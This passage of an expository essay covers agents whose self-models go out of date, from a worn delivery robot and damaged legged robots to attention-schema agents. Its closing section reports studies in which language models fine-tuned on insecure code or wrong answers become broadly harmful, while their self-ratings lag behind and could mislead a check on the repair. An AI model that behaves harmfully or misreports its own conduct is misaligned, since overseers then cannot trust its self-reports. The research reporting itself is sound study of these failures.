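Let $\theta$ be the agent as it now is and $\hat\theta$ the agent its old self-model describes. Let $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\hat\theta}$ be the best plans for each, and $V_\theta(\pi)$ the value of a plan when the real agent carries it out. The staleness loss is

$$V_\theta(\pi_\theta)-V_\theta(\pi_{\hat\theta})$$

Tětek and colleagues similarly measure the harm from self-modification as the value an agent could attain minus the value it does attain. The formula scores both plans by what the real agent can do, so the loss excludes anything that even a perfect self-model couldn't recover.

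If wear reduces the robot's success rate on the ramp from 95% to 50%, the ramp takes 12 minutes on average. A robot that still estimates its success rate at 95% keeps using the ramp, and its average trip takes 7.2 minutes longer than when it was new. Wear accounts for 3.2 of those minutes, because even a robot that knew its current success rate would need 8 minutes by the flat road. The other 4 minutes are the staleness loss.

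If the rate falls only to 80%, the ramp takes 7.2 minutes. The robot is slower than before and its self-model is wrong by 15 percentage points, but the staleness loss is zero because the ramp is still the better route. The same is true for any true rate above 75%, because an error in a self-model causes a loss only if it changes a decision.

The same error can start to waste time later, even if the robot doesn't change again. If the council straightens the flat road and it then takes 6 minutes, the ramp is worth taking only above 87.5%. The robot, at 80%, should then switch to the flat road, and it loses 1.2 minutes per trip until it does.

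The staleness loss can't be negative, since no plan does better than the best one. But correcting a self-model doesn't always recover the loss. The person with the film coupon knew exactly what she would do later, and she saw a worse film than she would have if she had overestimated her patience.

### How long an old record lasts

Suppose the robot estimates its success rate as the share of remembered trips on which it got up the ramp. It remembers 100 trips, 95 of them successful, when its true rate drops to 50%. After $n$ more trips, its estimate will be about

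$$\frac{95+0.5\,n}{100+n}$$

which reaches 75% when $n$ is 80. By then, the robot has lost 320 minutes. With 1,000 remembered trips it would need 800 more, so a longer record of good service makes the robot slower to notice that it has got worse.

It could instead forget old trips gradually. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, each new estimate is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. After $n$ trips at the new rate, the estimate is about $0.5+0.45\times0.9^n$. This drops below 75% after six trips and a loss of 24 minutes.

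The drawback is that the estimate is now roughly as unreliable as one based on only 19 trips. Three failures in a row lower it from 95% to 69%, even if nothing is wrong with the wheels. The robot with 100 remembered trips would need 27 failures in a row to make the same mistake. A false alarm also makes the robot switch to the flat road, where it gets no more evidence about its climbing.

### Why low estimates last longer

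Suppose a technician fits new tyres, restoring the true rate to 95%, but the robot still believes it is 50%. It takes the flat road on every trip and loses 3.2 minutes each time. Failures on the ramp eventually correct an overestimate, but this underestimate keeps the robot on the flat road, where trips go as it expects. After 100 trips, the underestimate has wasted as much time as the overestimate did before the robot with the long memory corrected it, and the robot will go on losing 3.2 minutes a trip indefinitely.

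Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. They offered it as another explanation of why people and organisations seem to avoid risk and resist change, which is usually attributed to their character.

A learner can come to underestimate an option even without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who tries something twice, then ten more times if the average result is positive but only once more if it is negative. The true average is zero. If the first two results average +1, the ten later ones bring the final average down to about +0.17. If they average −1, the single later result only brings it up to about −0.67. When the results have a standard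 deviation of 1, the learners' final estimates average −0.14, and 59% are below zero.

This bias fades if the learner keeps sampling for long enough, but Denrell proves that giving more weight to recent results doesn't remove it. Ideal Bayesian learners are right on average, but in the standard case where all distributions are normal, more than half of them still end up with estimates below what they correctly expected at the start.

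An agent whose abilities sometimes improve and sometimes decline should therefore tend to notice the declines and miss the improvements, at least for abilities it can choose not to use. But an overestimate can be the worse mistake. If slipping could throw the robot off the ramp and destroy it, one trip on the ramp based on an overestimate might do more harm than years of taking the flat road.

### Blaming the world

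So far, the robot has treated each failure as evidence about itself, but it might instead wrongly conclude that someone has polished the ramp. The mistake is harmless on this ramp, where the robot only needs to know that it gets up half the time. At the next ramp, however, it will still expect to succeed 95% of the time, until new failures lead it to conclude, again wrongly, that this ramp is slippery too.

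Blaming the world can also make an agent worse at the original task. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) gives the example of a team member who overrates himself. When the team does worse than he expected, he decides that his colleagues are lazy or untalented and takes over more of their work. This lowers the team's results further, which seems to confirm his low opinion of his colleagues.

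In their simplest model, the agent's output is

$$a+\varphi-L(e-\varphi)$$

plus some random noise. Here $a$ is the agent's ability, $\varphi$ is how good the conditions are, and $e$ is the conditions the agent prepares for. The function $L$ is the penalty for preparing for the wrong ones. The agent sees its total output but not the penalty by itself. It is certain of its ability, and learns about the conditions by Bayesian reasoning.

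Suppose the delivery robot adjusts its driving to its estimate of the roads' grip. Its motor has worn, so its true ability has fallen from 1 to 0, but the robot is still certain that its ability is 1. The true state of the roads is also 0. Let the penalty $L$ be 0.24 times the square of the error for errors up to 2, and a straight line beyond that, because the model requires the slope of $L$ to stay below 1.

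At first, the robot drives correctly for the roads and expects a score of 1, but it gets 0. If it couldn't change how it drove, it would settle on the belief that the roads were at −0.83. It would then explain its score of 0 as $1-0.83$ minus a penalty of 0.17 for driving as if the roads were better than that.

But the robot can change how it drives. It prepares for roads at −0.83 and expects a score of 0.17. Since the roads are really at 0, it gets −0.17. It concludes that the roads must be worse than it thought, at about −1.14, and drives more cautiously still. This continues until the score it expects matches the score it gets. If $x$ is the size of its error about the roads, this happens when

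$$1-x=-0.24\,x^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-0.96}}{0.48}\approx1.67$$

The robot now scores −0.67 every day, as it expects. With an accurate self-model it would score 0, so its staleness loss is 0.67. Its error about the roads has doubled because it could act on what it learned.

Raising the penalty for mistakes doesn't teach the robot to avoid them. With a penalty of 0.16 times the squared error, its error would settle at 1.25 and its loss at 0.25. The larger penalty makes its cautious driving lower its scores more, so it has to believe the roads are worse to explain them. Heidhues and colleagues prove that this happens more generally. They also show that the agent may give up too easily. If another job offered a score of −0.3, the robot would take it, though it could do better in its present job by driving normally.

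Underrating its ability by 1 would do much less harm. The robot would score higher than it expected and conclude that the roads were better than they are. But driving for good roads would then lower its scores and reduce its overestimate of the roads. It would end up with an error of 0.83 and a loss of only 0.17.

On the ramp, by contrast, the underestimate did the lasting damage. The ramp robot would have revised its self-model but stopped collecting evidence, whereas the robot that blames the roads collects evidence every day but never uses it to lower its estimate of its motor. Heidhues and colleagues defend this assumption by citing research suggesting that people are very reluctant to lower their opinions of themselves. A machine could have the same fault if it read its motor's power from the factory specification. Heidhues and colleagues also show that an agent can learn about its ability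 and still end up with the same errors if it overestimates its own contribution.

There is some evidence that people do this. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports results that support the theory. Letting biased participants experiment and gather new information didn't help them, and in some cases made things worse.

### Predicting oneself for the wrong reasons

An agent can also be wrong about its motives. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2024) models an agent that remembers what it did but not why, and works out its reasons using a flattering view of itself. Suppose a smoker counts future harm at 70% of its real size when she decides how much to smoke, but believes she counts it at 90%. She smokes more than she expected and concludes that she must enjoy it more than she thought. That belief makes her smoke even more, which she then has to explain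 too.

Let $\kappa$ be the future harm from each unit of smoking, and $l$ the weight she gives to her general belief about how enjoyable smoking is, with the rest going to how it seems on the day. Her overestimate of the enjoyment settles at

$$\frac{(0.9-0.7)\,\kappa}{1-l}$$

If $l$ is one half, this is 40% of the harm. She can now predict perfectly how much she will smoke, because her two mistakes cancel. They stop cancelling if something changes. If she learns that smoking is more harmful than she thought, she will expect to cut down more than she does. Similarly, a dieter may learn that he can't keep to one diet and still be just as confident about the next.

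Accurate self-prediction in familiar circumstances is therefore weak evidence of an accurate self-model. Heidhues and colleagues apply this to a study of people who take out payday loans, which are small, expensive loans until the next wage. From the choices and predictions of inexperienced borrowers, the study estimated that they gave the future a weight of 0.73 but thought they gave it 0.92. For experienced borrowers, both estimates were 0.86. If borrowers had learned the truth about themselves, the weight they thought they gave should have fallen to about 0.73. Instead, the weight they actually gave rose most of the way towards 0.92, which is closer to what the theory predicts. Experienced borrowers still overestimated how strongly they would respond to a reward for borrowing less.

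The study's researchers proposed instead that borrowers had understood their impatience all along and learned how painful repayment is. This could explain why the borrowers' predictions improved, but it doesn't explain their mistake about the reward as easily.

### What each remedy assumes

Forgetting works if old evidence loses value at a steady rate and new evidence keeps coming in. The robot on the flat road gets no new evidence about how well it climbs, so forgetting can't help.

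Change detection lets an agent keep its full record until something seems to have broken. A failure on the ramp is ten times as likely at a success rate of 50% as at 95%, and a success is about half as likely. In one standard method, the robot keeps a running product of these ratios, multiplying in one after each trip and resetting the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1. If the product reaches 1,000, the robot discards its record. After a real drop to 50%, this takes eight or nine trips on average, and a healthy robot has a false alarm less than once in a thousand trips. But the designer has to know roughly what a breakdown would look like. The method also relies on surprising results, so it doesn't work for the robot that blames the roads, which sees none. Heidhues and colleagues prove that even with unlimited data, the unexplained variation in such an agent's results exactly matches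 what the agent expects.

Deliberate self-testing produces evidence that ordinary behaviour doesn't. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested programs that learned a model of a small maze and practised in that model, taking ten imaginary steps for every real one. When he blocked their usual path, two programs of the same basic design found another way after about 800 steps. When he left the usual path open and added a shortcut, only one of them found it. That program added a bonus of $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ to the value of any action it hadn't tried for $n$ steps, where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the bonus. Sutton changed the maze rather than the program, but a record of what an action leads to goes out of date in the same way when either one changes.

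A similar bonus would help the repaired robot. If it believes it succeeds on the ramp 50% of the time, it expects the ramp to take 4 minutes longer than the flat road. With a bonus of $0.4\sqrt{n}$ minutes, it would try the ramp again after 100 trips. If it also used the forgetting factor, each success would raise its estimate and make the next test come sooner, and after seven successes in a row it would go back to using the ramp regularly, about 240 trips in. If nobody had repaired the robot, each test would add 4 minutes on average. Sutton's program likewise earned slightly less than its rival before the shortcut opened, and he expected it to do worse in the long run in a maze that never changed.

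Testing can also expose misattribution. If the robot that blames the roads drove normally for a day, it would expect a score of −1.33 and get 0. Heidhues and colleagues note that forcing their agent to keep using two different actions would make its predictions fail for at least one of them. The agent would still have to be willing to doubt its ability, and its designer would have to be sure that the tests were safe, which rules out having a robot jump to learn whether it can survive a fall.

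A log of reasons would help the smoker. Heidhues and colleagues point out that their agent would learn the truth about the world, despite its flattering view of itself, if it remembered what it had observed before each choice. Relying on such a log assumes that an agent knows its real reasons when it acts, and psychologists have long doubted that people do.

An agent could also model how quickly it changes. Suppose the robot knows that technicians repair a faulty robot with a probability of 1% per trip, without telling it. After $n$ trips on the flat road, its expected success rate on the ramp is

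$$0.5+0.45\,(1-0.99^{\,n})$$

which passes 75% after 81 trips. The robot then goes back to the ramp without needing a bonus. A planner that also valued the information would try it sooner. This is the most principled of the remedies, but the repair rate is one more belief that can go out of date. If the company moved the robot to a depot with no technicians, it would keep returning to the ramp to check for repairs that nobody had made.

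## Experiments that build, remove or break a self-model

The delivery robot only had to keep one number up to date. A robot that loses part of a leg has a harder problem, because its self-model then describes a body of the wrong shape.

### A robot that infers its own shape

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson reported experiments on a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints and sensors for its body's tilt. Its program started with no information about how the robot's parts fitted together. They could have formed a single long chain, for example, or any of many branching shapes.

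1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. The program searches for self-models that would explain the record. Each is a simulated body, and the program keeps 15 of them.
3. It searches for a movement on which the 15 models disagree as much as possible.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program revises the models to fit everything recorded so far.
5. After 16 movements, the program takes the most accurate model and searches in simulation for a way to move that body forward.
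6. The robot moves in the way that worked best in the simulation.

Step 3 makes each movement an experiment. Suppose two models differ only in the length of the right leg. If both predict a tilt of 10° when the robot lifts its left leg, lifting it won't help to choose between them. If they predict tilts of 5° and 15° when the robot pushes with its right leg, the result will count against at least one. Bongard described the method to Scientific American as "a rough analogue of natural selection", since models that predict the tilt correctly are kept and the others are discarded.

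The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The program started again from its old self-model, keeping the arrangement of the limbs and changing only their sizes. The researchers compared it with two programs that used the same number of movements and about as much computing but chose the movements at random. Each program ran 30 times before the damage and 30 times after.

| | Random movements, all made before modelling | Random movements, alternating with modelling | Movements chosen for disagreement |
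|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the right arrangement of limbs | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| Average error of the model before damage | 9.6 cm | 9.7 cm | 7.3 cm |
| Average error in the length of the broken leg | 5.6 cm | 4.6 cm | 2.2 cm |

The intact robot threw itself forward like an inchworm, and the damaged one hobbled. The simulation didn't predict the distances exactly, but the robot moved forward consistently, which it didn't do when it moved at random.

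These gaits came from an unusually good self-model. In more than half of the runs, the program got the robot's shape wrong, and it had no direct way to check. Disagreement among its models correlated moderately with error (about 0.43), so the researchers picked the run whose models agreed most. They also made the repair easier by letting the program assume that only the sizes of the limbs had changed, so it could not have represented a leg that had come off and been put back in the wrong place.

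The comparison supports choosing movements carefully when learning a self-model. It doesn't test whether the robot needed one, because all three programs built one. The researchers argued that without an internal model, recovery by trial and error would take hundreds or thousands of physical tests.

### Self-models from motion data and video

Later robots learned self-models with neural networks, which need fewer assumptions about the body. In 2019, Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson had a robot arm make about a thousand random movements and trained a network to predict where each command would move the arm. The arm then used the network to plan how to pick up objects and put them down. It succeeded every time when it could correct its position after each step, but only 44% of the time when it had to carry out the whole plan without feedback. Feedback can therefore make up for a fairly inaccurate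 self-model.

The researchers then replaced part of the arm with a deformed part. The network's predictions no longer matched the arm's movements, which revealed the change. After further training, the arm could do its task almost as well as before.

A model that predicts only the position of the hand doesn't help a robot arm keep its elbow away from a wall. In 2022, Boyuan Chen and colleagues addressed this by surrounding an arm with five cameras and training a network to predict whether the arm's body would occupy a given point in space when its joints were at given angles. The predictions were accurate to about 1% of the space the arm could reach. The arm could use them to plan movements around obstacles and to identify which part had changed after damage. In 2025, Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson achieved something similar, including recovery from damage, with a short recording from an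 ordinary video camera.

These experiments show that a robot can learn an accurate self-model and notice when it goes out of date. Like the 2006 study, they don't compare the robot with an equally capable system that lacks a self-model, so they don't show whether the robot could have recovered without one.

### Recovery without a diagnosis

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a six-legged robot that recovers from damage without diagnosing it. Before the robot is used, a program simulates it undamaged and tries 40 million gaits. The program groups the gaits by how much of the time each leg spends on the ground and keeps the fastest in each group. This produces a map of about 13,000 gaits with a predicted speed for each.

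If the robot slows down, it picks a promising gait from the map, walks that way for five seconds and measures its speed. It then corrects its predictions for that gait and for similar ones. After a single trial, the new prediction for a gait $x$ is roughly

$$\mu(x)=P(x)+k(x,\chi)\,\big[p-P(\chi)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the map's original prediction, $\chi$ is the gait the robot tried, $p$ is the speed it measured, and $k$ is the similarity of the two gaits on a scale from 0 to 1.

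Suppose the map predicts 0.40 metres per second for a gait, but the robot manages only 0.10. The prediction for a similar gait, with a $k$ of 0.5, falls from 0.38 to $0.38-0.5\times0.30=0.23$. A gait that uses the legs quite differently keeps its prediction of 0.35, so the robot tries that one next. It stops searching once it has measured a speed that is at least 90% of the highest it still predicts for any gait.

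With one leg missing, the physical robot typically reached 0.21 metres per second, and with two missing it reached 0.17. Across four kinds of damage, recovery took a median of eight trials and about a minute. A standard hand-designed gait reached 0.24 metres per second on the intact robot but only 0.04 with a leg missing. If a robot kept using that gait after losing a leg because its self-model was out of date, its staleness loss would be at least 0.17 metres per second (0.21 minus 0.04).

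### A stale self-model put to use

Cully and colleagues describe the map as the robot's intuitions about what it can do. The robot uses this record of its abilities to choose how to walk, so the map is a self-model, even though it contains no description of the legs. It was never perfectly accurate, because it came from a simulation, but losing a leg makes many of its predictions badly wrong. The robot recovers by using this outdated self-model as a first guess.

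To test whether the old predictions were useful, Cully and colleagues removed each leg in turn from a simulated robot and disabled parts of the method. The table shows the median speed each version reached.

| What the damaged robot starts with | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| The map with its old predictions | 0.26 m/s | 0.31 m/s |
| The same gaits, all with the same predicted speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
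| The same gaits, tried at random | 0.21 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| No map, searching all possible gaits | 0.04 m/s | 0.08 m/s |

The old predictions made the robot about 30% faster after 17 trials. They still helped because damage doesn't affect all gaits equally. A gait that hardly uses the missing leg may be nearly as fast as they predict, and a few trials are enough to rule out groups of gaits that depend on that leg. The robot also has little confidence in the old predictions, so a single bad result can overturn them.

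But most of the benefit came from the list of gaits. Picking from it at random was about five times as good as searching without it. Damage to the robot affects the list less than the predictions, because the list only has to contain a gait that still works. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019), a related method also assumes that something will still work after damage, which is true mainly of complex machines such as humanoids and robots with many legs.

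The assumption that the map contains an action that will work sometimes fails. Cully and colleagues also tested a robot arm with eight joints, which had to drop a ball into a bin, under 14 kinds of damage. For 12 of them, it got close enough to the bin in every run. For the other two, it succeeded in only 60% and 80% of runs, because its map did not include the positions that would have worked, and correcting the map's predictions could not add them.

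A diagnosis would also be more useful for a new task. Bongard's robot could have used its revised self-model to work out how to turn round. The six-legged robot's map contains only speeds for walking forward, so even after recovering, the robot has no record of which leg is missing. Its success shows that a robot can recover without an up-to-date model of its body's shape, but not that it could recover as quickly with no self-model, because building the map required a detailed simulation of its body.

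### Giving an agent a record of its attention

Removing a self-model is a more direct test of whether an agent needs it. Michael Graziano's attention schema theory holds that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention, much as it controls the arm using a model of the arm. In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (2021), Wilterson and Graziano built a simple agent with and without such a model.

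Wilterson and Graziano trained an agent to follow a ball falling through a grid and catch it with a paddle. At each step, random black pixels fill the grid and hide the ball. The agent can move a small window that is free of this noise, and the window serves as its attention. A second grid, the attention schema, marks the window's current position. When Wilterson and Graziano removed the schema before training, the agent was worse at learning the task.

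An earlier experiment had the schema wired in, which left open whether an agent would develop one by itself. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, replaced it with a black square that the agent could move freely. Nothing linked the square to the window. The average rewards they report let us calculate how often each agent caught the ball.

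| Agent | Balls caught |
|---|---|
| Trained with a square it could move freely | 93% |
| Trained with a copy of the window's position | 94% |
| Trained with the free square, then tested with the square moving at random | 49% |
| Trained without a square for about as long | 29% |

The agent had learned to use the square as a rough record of its attention. The square didn't follow the window exactly, but it didn't have to, because the noisy picture already gave some clues. A separate network could pick the window's position out of 64 possibilities with 60% accuracy from the picture alone, and with 81% accuracy when it also had the square.

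Moving the square at random did the most harm at intermediate noise levels, where the agent couldn't easily tell from the picture where its attention was. It did little harm when there was no noise, because the agent could see the ball everywhere, or when every pixel outside the window was black, because the window was easy to see. Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent at each noise level, so the exact pattern is uncertain. But it fits the earlier example of the robot with a bumper, which could also do without a record of itself.

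This test may not be specific to self-models. To save computing time, Piefke and colleagues had removed the memory of past pictures that the 2021 agent had, so the position of the square was probably their agent's only way to carry information from one step to the next. An agent trained without it lacked a memory as well as a self-model, and an ordinary memory might have done the same job.

An attention schema may also help agents understand one another. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) trained groups of agents, and in preliminary results those using a schema as a recurrent internal control did best. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), agents with a schema were better at judging what other agents were attending to, and their own attention was easier for others to judge. Pairs of agents with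 a schema also did better at painting a scene together. The gains were specific to tasks like these, so the extra components weren't simply making the networks more capable overall.

### Networks trained to predict themselves

A possible reason why such agents are easier to read is that learning to predict oneself makes one more predictable. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, sort photographs or judge whether film reviews were positive. Some of the networks also had to output the current values of their own internal units. Training minimised the total

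$$\mathcal{L}=w_c L_c+\frac{w_s}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat a_i-a_i)^2$$

where $L_c$ is the error on the main task, $a_i$ is the value of unit $i$, $\hat a_i$ is the network's prediction of it, and the weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ set the importance of each task. A network can reduce the second term by predicting its units better or by changing the units so that they are easier to predict.

The networks became simpler by two measures. The connections in the final layer varied less in strength, and an estimate of how many parameters the network effectively used was lower. That estimate fell further as self-prediction received more weight. Accuracy stayed about the same on the digits, didn't improve on the photographs and rose slightly on the film reviews. But when self-prediction had a weight of 20 or more, the smallest digit networks largely failed to learn the digits.

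This result shows an effect of training a network to predict itself, not of the network using a self-model. The network's classification of a digit doesn't depend on its predictions about itself, and Premakumar and colleagues removed the outputs that made those predictions before measuring complexity. In the digit networks, the final layer also receives the values it has to predict as input, so it could in principle just copy them. The comparison was with networks that had no extra task, so another extra task might have simplified the networks as much.

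*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) tested a self-model that a network uses. The network disables or replaces some of its own parts, observes how its performance changes, and learns to predict the effect of changes it hasn't tried. Disabling parts one at a time isn't enough, because if two parts do the same job, performance suffers only when both are removed.

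Across 30 training runs, raising the number of pairs the network tested from 4 to 56 cut its average prediction error from 0.034 to 0.015. To check that the network was learning about its own structure, Tomaszewski shuffled the records so that each change was matched with the result of a different change. The error was then about five times as large as with the correct records.

The network next had to choose how to reorganise itself. One version used its self-model to choose, while another had the same self-model but chose at random. On a normalised scale, the choices fell short of the best option by an average of 0.26 when the network used the self-model and 0.38 when it chose at random. This comparison is cleaner than removing a self-model before training, because both versions had the same experience and knowledge.

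But choosing at random is a weak baseline. The self-model did not do significantly better than a third version, which kept a simple memory of what had happened after each change. In a larger image-recognition network, self-modelling made the network no more robust than spending the same effort on testing repairs directly. The self-model was most useful where parts duplicated each other's work, and it didn't reliably identify parts that only worked well together. Tomaszewski therefore doesn't claim that self-modelling is generally better than simpler strategies.

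### Throwing through prisms

People's models of their own bodies can also go wrong and recover within minutes. In the usual experiment, someone throws at a target while wearing prism glasses, which shift everything she sees to one side. If they shift it 10° to the right, her first throw lands about 10° too far right. Her throws get closer over the next dozen or so attempts. When she takes the glasses off, she misses to the left.

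A simple model of this assumes that she corrects a fixed share $b$ of each miss. If $c_n$ is her total correction after $n$ throws, then

$$c_{n+1}=c_n+b\,(10-c_n),\qquad\text{so}\qquad c_n=10\,\big(1-(1-b)^n\big)$$

With $b=0.2$, the correction reaches 8.9° after ten throws, and she misses by 1.1°. If she then takes the glasses off, her self-model is out of date again, as it was when she first put them on. She still applies the correction, so her next throw lands 8.9° to the left.

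People who have adapted to prism glasses miss targets after taking them off, even though they know the glasses are gone. If they had been hitting the target by deliberately aiming to one side, they could have stopped doing so once the glasses came off. Something other than their stated beliefs must therefore be guiding the arm. One explanation is the comparator model, which *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self* (Kahl, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) describes as a continuous comparison between the sensations a person predicts from her movements and those she receives. A lasting difference changes the predictions.

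In a 2006 experiment, Pietro Mazzoni and John Krakauer separated this process from success at the task. Participants moved a cursor on a screen that went 45° to one side of where they aimed. When told to compensate by aiming at a neighbouring target, they immediately began to hit the right one. Over the following trials, however, their aim got worse. The cursor still wasn't going where their arm movements would normally have sent it, and they adapted to this difference even though doing so spoiled a strategy that was working.

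A group led by the neuroscientist Thomas Thach reported in 1996 that some patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, kept missing to the same side while they wore prisms and had little or no after-effect when they took the prisms off. These patients could still throw at a target, so they could act towards a goal even though they couldn't adjust as other people do when the link between sight and movement changed.

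The same group found that adapting an overhand throw usually didn't change how the person threw underhand, so the brain doesn't seem to store one general correction for the arm. It can also keep more than one correction for the same movement. Kahl and colleagues give the example of an inline skater who takes off her skates and immediately walks normally. People who practised throwing with and without prisms for several weeks could likewise hit the target on the first throw either way.

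## Whether language models' self-descriptions keep up with changes to them

A language model gets no feedback on whether what it says about itself is accurate unless someone builds it in. By contrast, someone who takes off prism glasses soon corrects her aim because she can see where each throw lands.

A language model first learns to continue text from a huge collection, most of which people wrote before the model existed. That text can teach it how people describe AI systems, but not what this particular model does. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples that may include answers to questions about itself. Finally, a prompt may give it a name, a character and a list of tools. Its behaviour can change again whenever someone fine-tunes it further, gives it a memory of past sessions or connects it to new software, but its self-description may stay the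 same. A model that has learned to say it can't look things up online may still say so after an engineer connects it to a search engine. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues revise their self-models after every action, whereas a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed while people use it.

A model's description of itself can also differ from its prediction of what it will do, and both can differ from its behavior. Suppose a programming assistant describes itself as careful about security and predicts that, if asked for a login page, it would guard against malicious input. It then writes the page without that protection. A researcher who compared only the description and the prediction would miss the mismatch with the code.

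### Retraining a model and asking it again

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character of their reply to a prompt. They also trained other models to predict these features from records of the original models' behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. If the records had contained all the information Llama used to predict itself, GPT-4o should have done at least as well.

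In one experiment, researchers took a language model already trained to predict its own behaviour and trained it further on another model's ordinary answers, which changed how it behaved. When they asked it to predict itself again, its predictions followed the change, although they had given it no new examples of self-prediction. However, the method worked only on simple tasks.

A model's self-descriptions can sometimes keep up with changes to it without any training in self-prediction. In an experiment in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers trained a small model to use an arbitrary word, from a set of 50, as the first or second word of its reply to each of 500 questions. When they later asked the model which word it would use, it often answered correctly. This may not require much self-knowledge. Training had linked each question to a word, and the request for a prediction contained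 the same question, so the link alone could produce the right answer.

That explanation works less well for general habits. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices or insecure code, none of which described the habit. Some of the models could then describe it themselves. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a model that stated, "The code I write is insecure."

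### Harmful fine-tuning and its reversal

Fine-tuning on a narrow fault can make a model harmful in much broader ways, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, misaligned models this way and then realigned them. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, then on the same questions with right answers. In a second version, they used 6,000 programming tasks, first with insecure code and then with secure code.

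At each stage, they gave the model 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. They also asked it to rate itself, for example as good or evil, without showing it any of its earlier answers. The scores below are averages across the three model sizes and run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most harmful.

| | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
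| After right trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models scored 0.07 for harmfulness and rated themselves close to zero. Across 15 original and fine-tuned models, the correlation between harmfulness scores and self-ratings was 0.79, so the self-ratings broadly followed the changes.

The models' self-ratings followed the harmful training better than the trivia repair. After the models were given the right trivia answers, the largest model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, but the two smaller models still averaged about 0.56. The smaller models' self-ratings had fallen much further than their actual harmfulness, so anyone who relied on the ratings to check the repair would have stopped too early.

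Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Vaugrante and colleagues collected ten answers to each harmful prompt and counted only the worst, but averaged the self-ratings. A model that gave one terrible answer in ten would score as very harmful, even if "mostly harmless" was a fair description of it.

The rise in self-rated harmfulness can also be explained without self-knowledge. A model that has learned to write like a villain may call itself evil because villains in stories do. Its self-rating would then be another effect of the training rather than a report on it. The rating would still be useful as a warning, but it might fail for a model that had learned to do harm while sounding respectable.

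### Training on out-of-date explanations

Training a model to explain its behaviour may change that behaviour and make the explanations wrong. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Introspective Coupling*. They gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and trained it to explain how its answer would change without the hint.

Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it. The training example then teaches the model to say that removing the hint would change its answer to B. But by the end of training, the model may answer B either way, and the correct explanation would then be that the hint makes no difference.

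Guo and colleagues limited such changes by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_M(e\mid q)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{M_0}(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term penalises the model $M$ for failing to give the original model's explanation $e$ in reply to a question $q$ about its behaviour. The second penalises it for answering an ordinary prompt $x$ differently from the original model $M_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The model's behaviour still changed somewhat. When the old and new explanations conflicted, the trained model gave the one that fitted its current behaviour 79% of the time. In other tests, this figure was 82% for moral judgements about people's stories and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. Without the second term, the explanations fitted the old model better than the new one.

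A model can learn to describe its present self from descriptions of its past self, as long as the two stay similar enough. When the researchers corrupted some of the explanations, the effect appeared only if at least 70% of them were right for the model at that moment. But the effect also appeared when every explanation came from a different model, whose explanations agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Perhaps consistent mistakes do less damage than random ones. A test with different learning rates also suggested that similarity doesn't fully account for the effect.

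The model's explanations also reflected later training. Guo and colleagues trained it further on nonsense questions with invented answers but no explanations. It could then explain its behaviour on those questions 90.5% of the time, while a version not trained on them did no better than chance.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained four models on records of how often the models behaved in certain ways. The models got better at predicting the rates in the records, but the training also changed their behaviour. When the researchers measured the behaviour again, they found that the models' predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training. The improvement didn't carry over well to other kinds of behaviour.

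Self-prediction and general self-description differ partly in how much behaviour the model has to report on. A model that predicts one of its answers can use much of the same computation that would produce the answer. But no single computation shows that it gives in to pressure on 30% of history questions, so fine-tuning may only teach it to recite the figure. If this explanation, which is Blandfort and Pawar's, is right, self-prediction should go out of date more slowly than general self-description.

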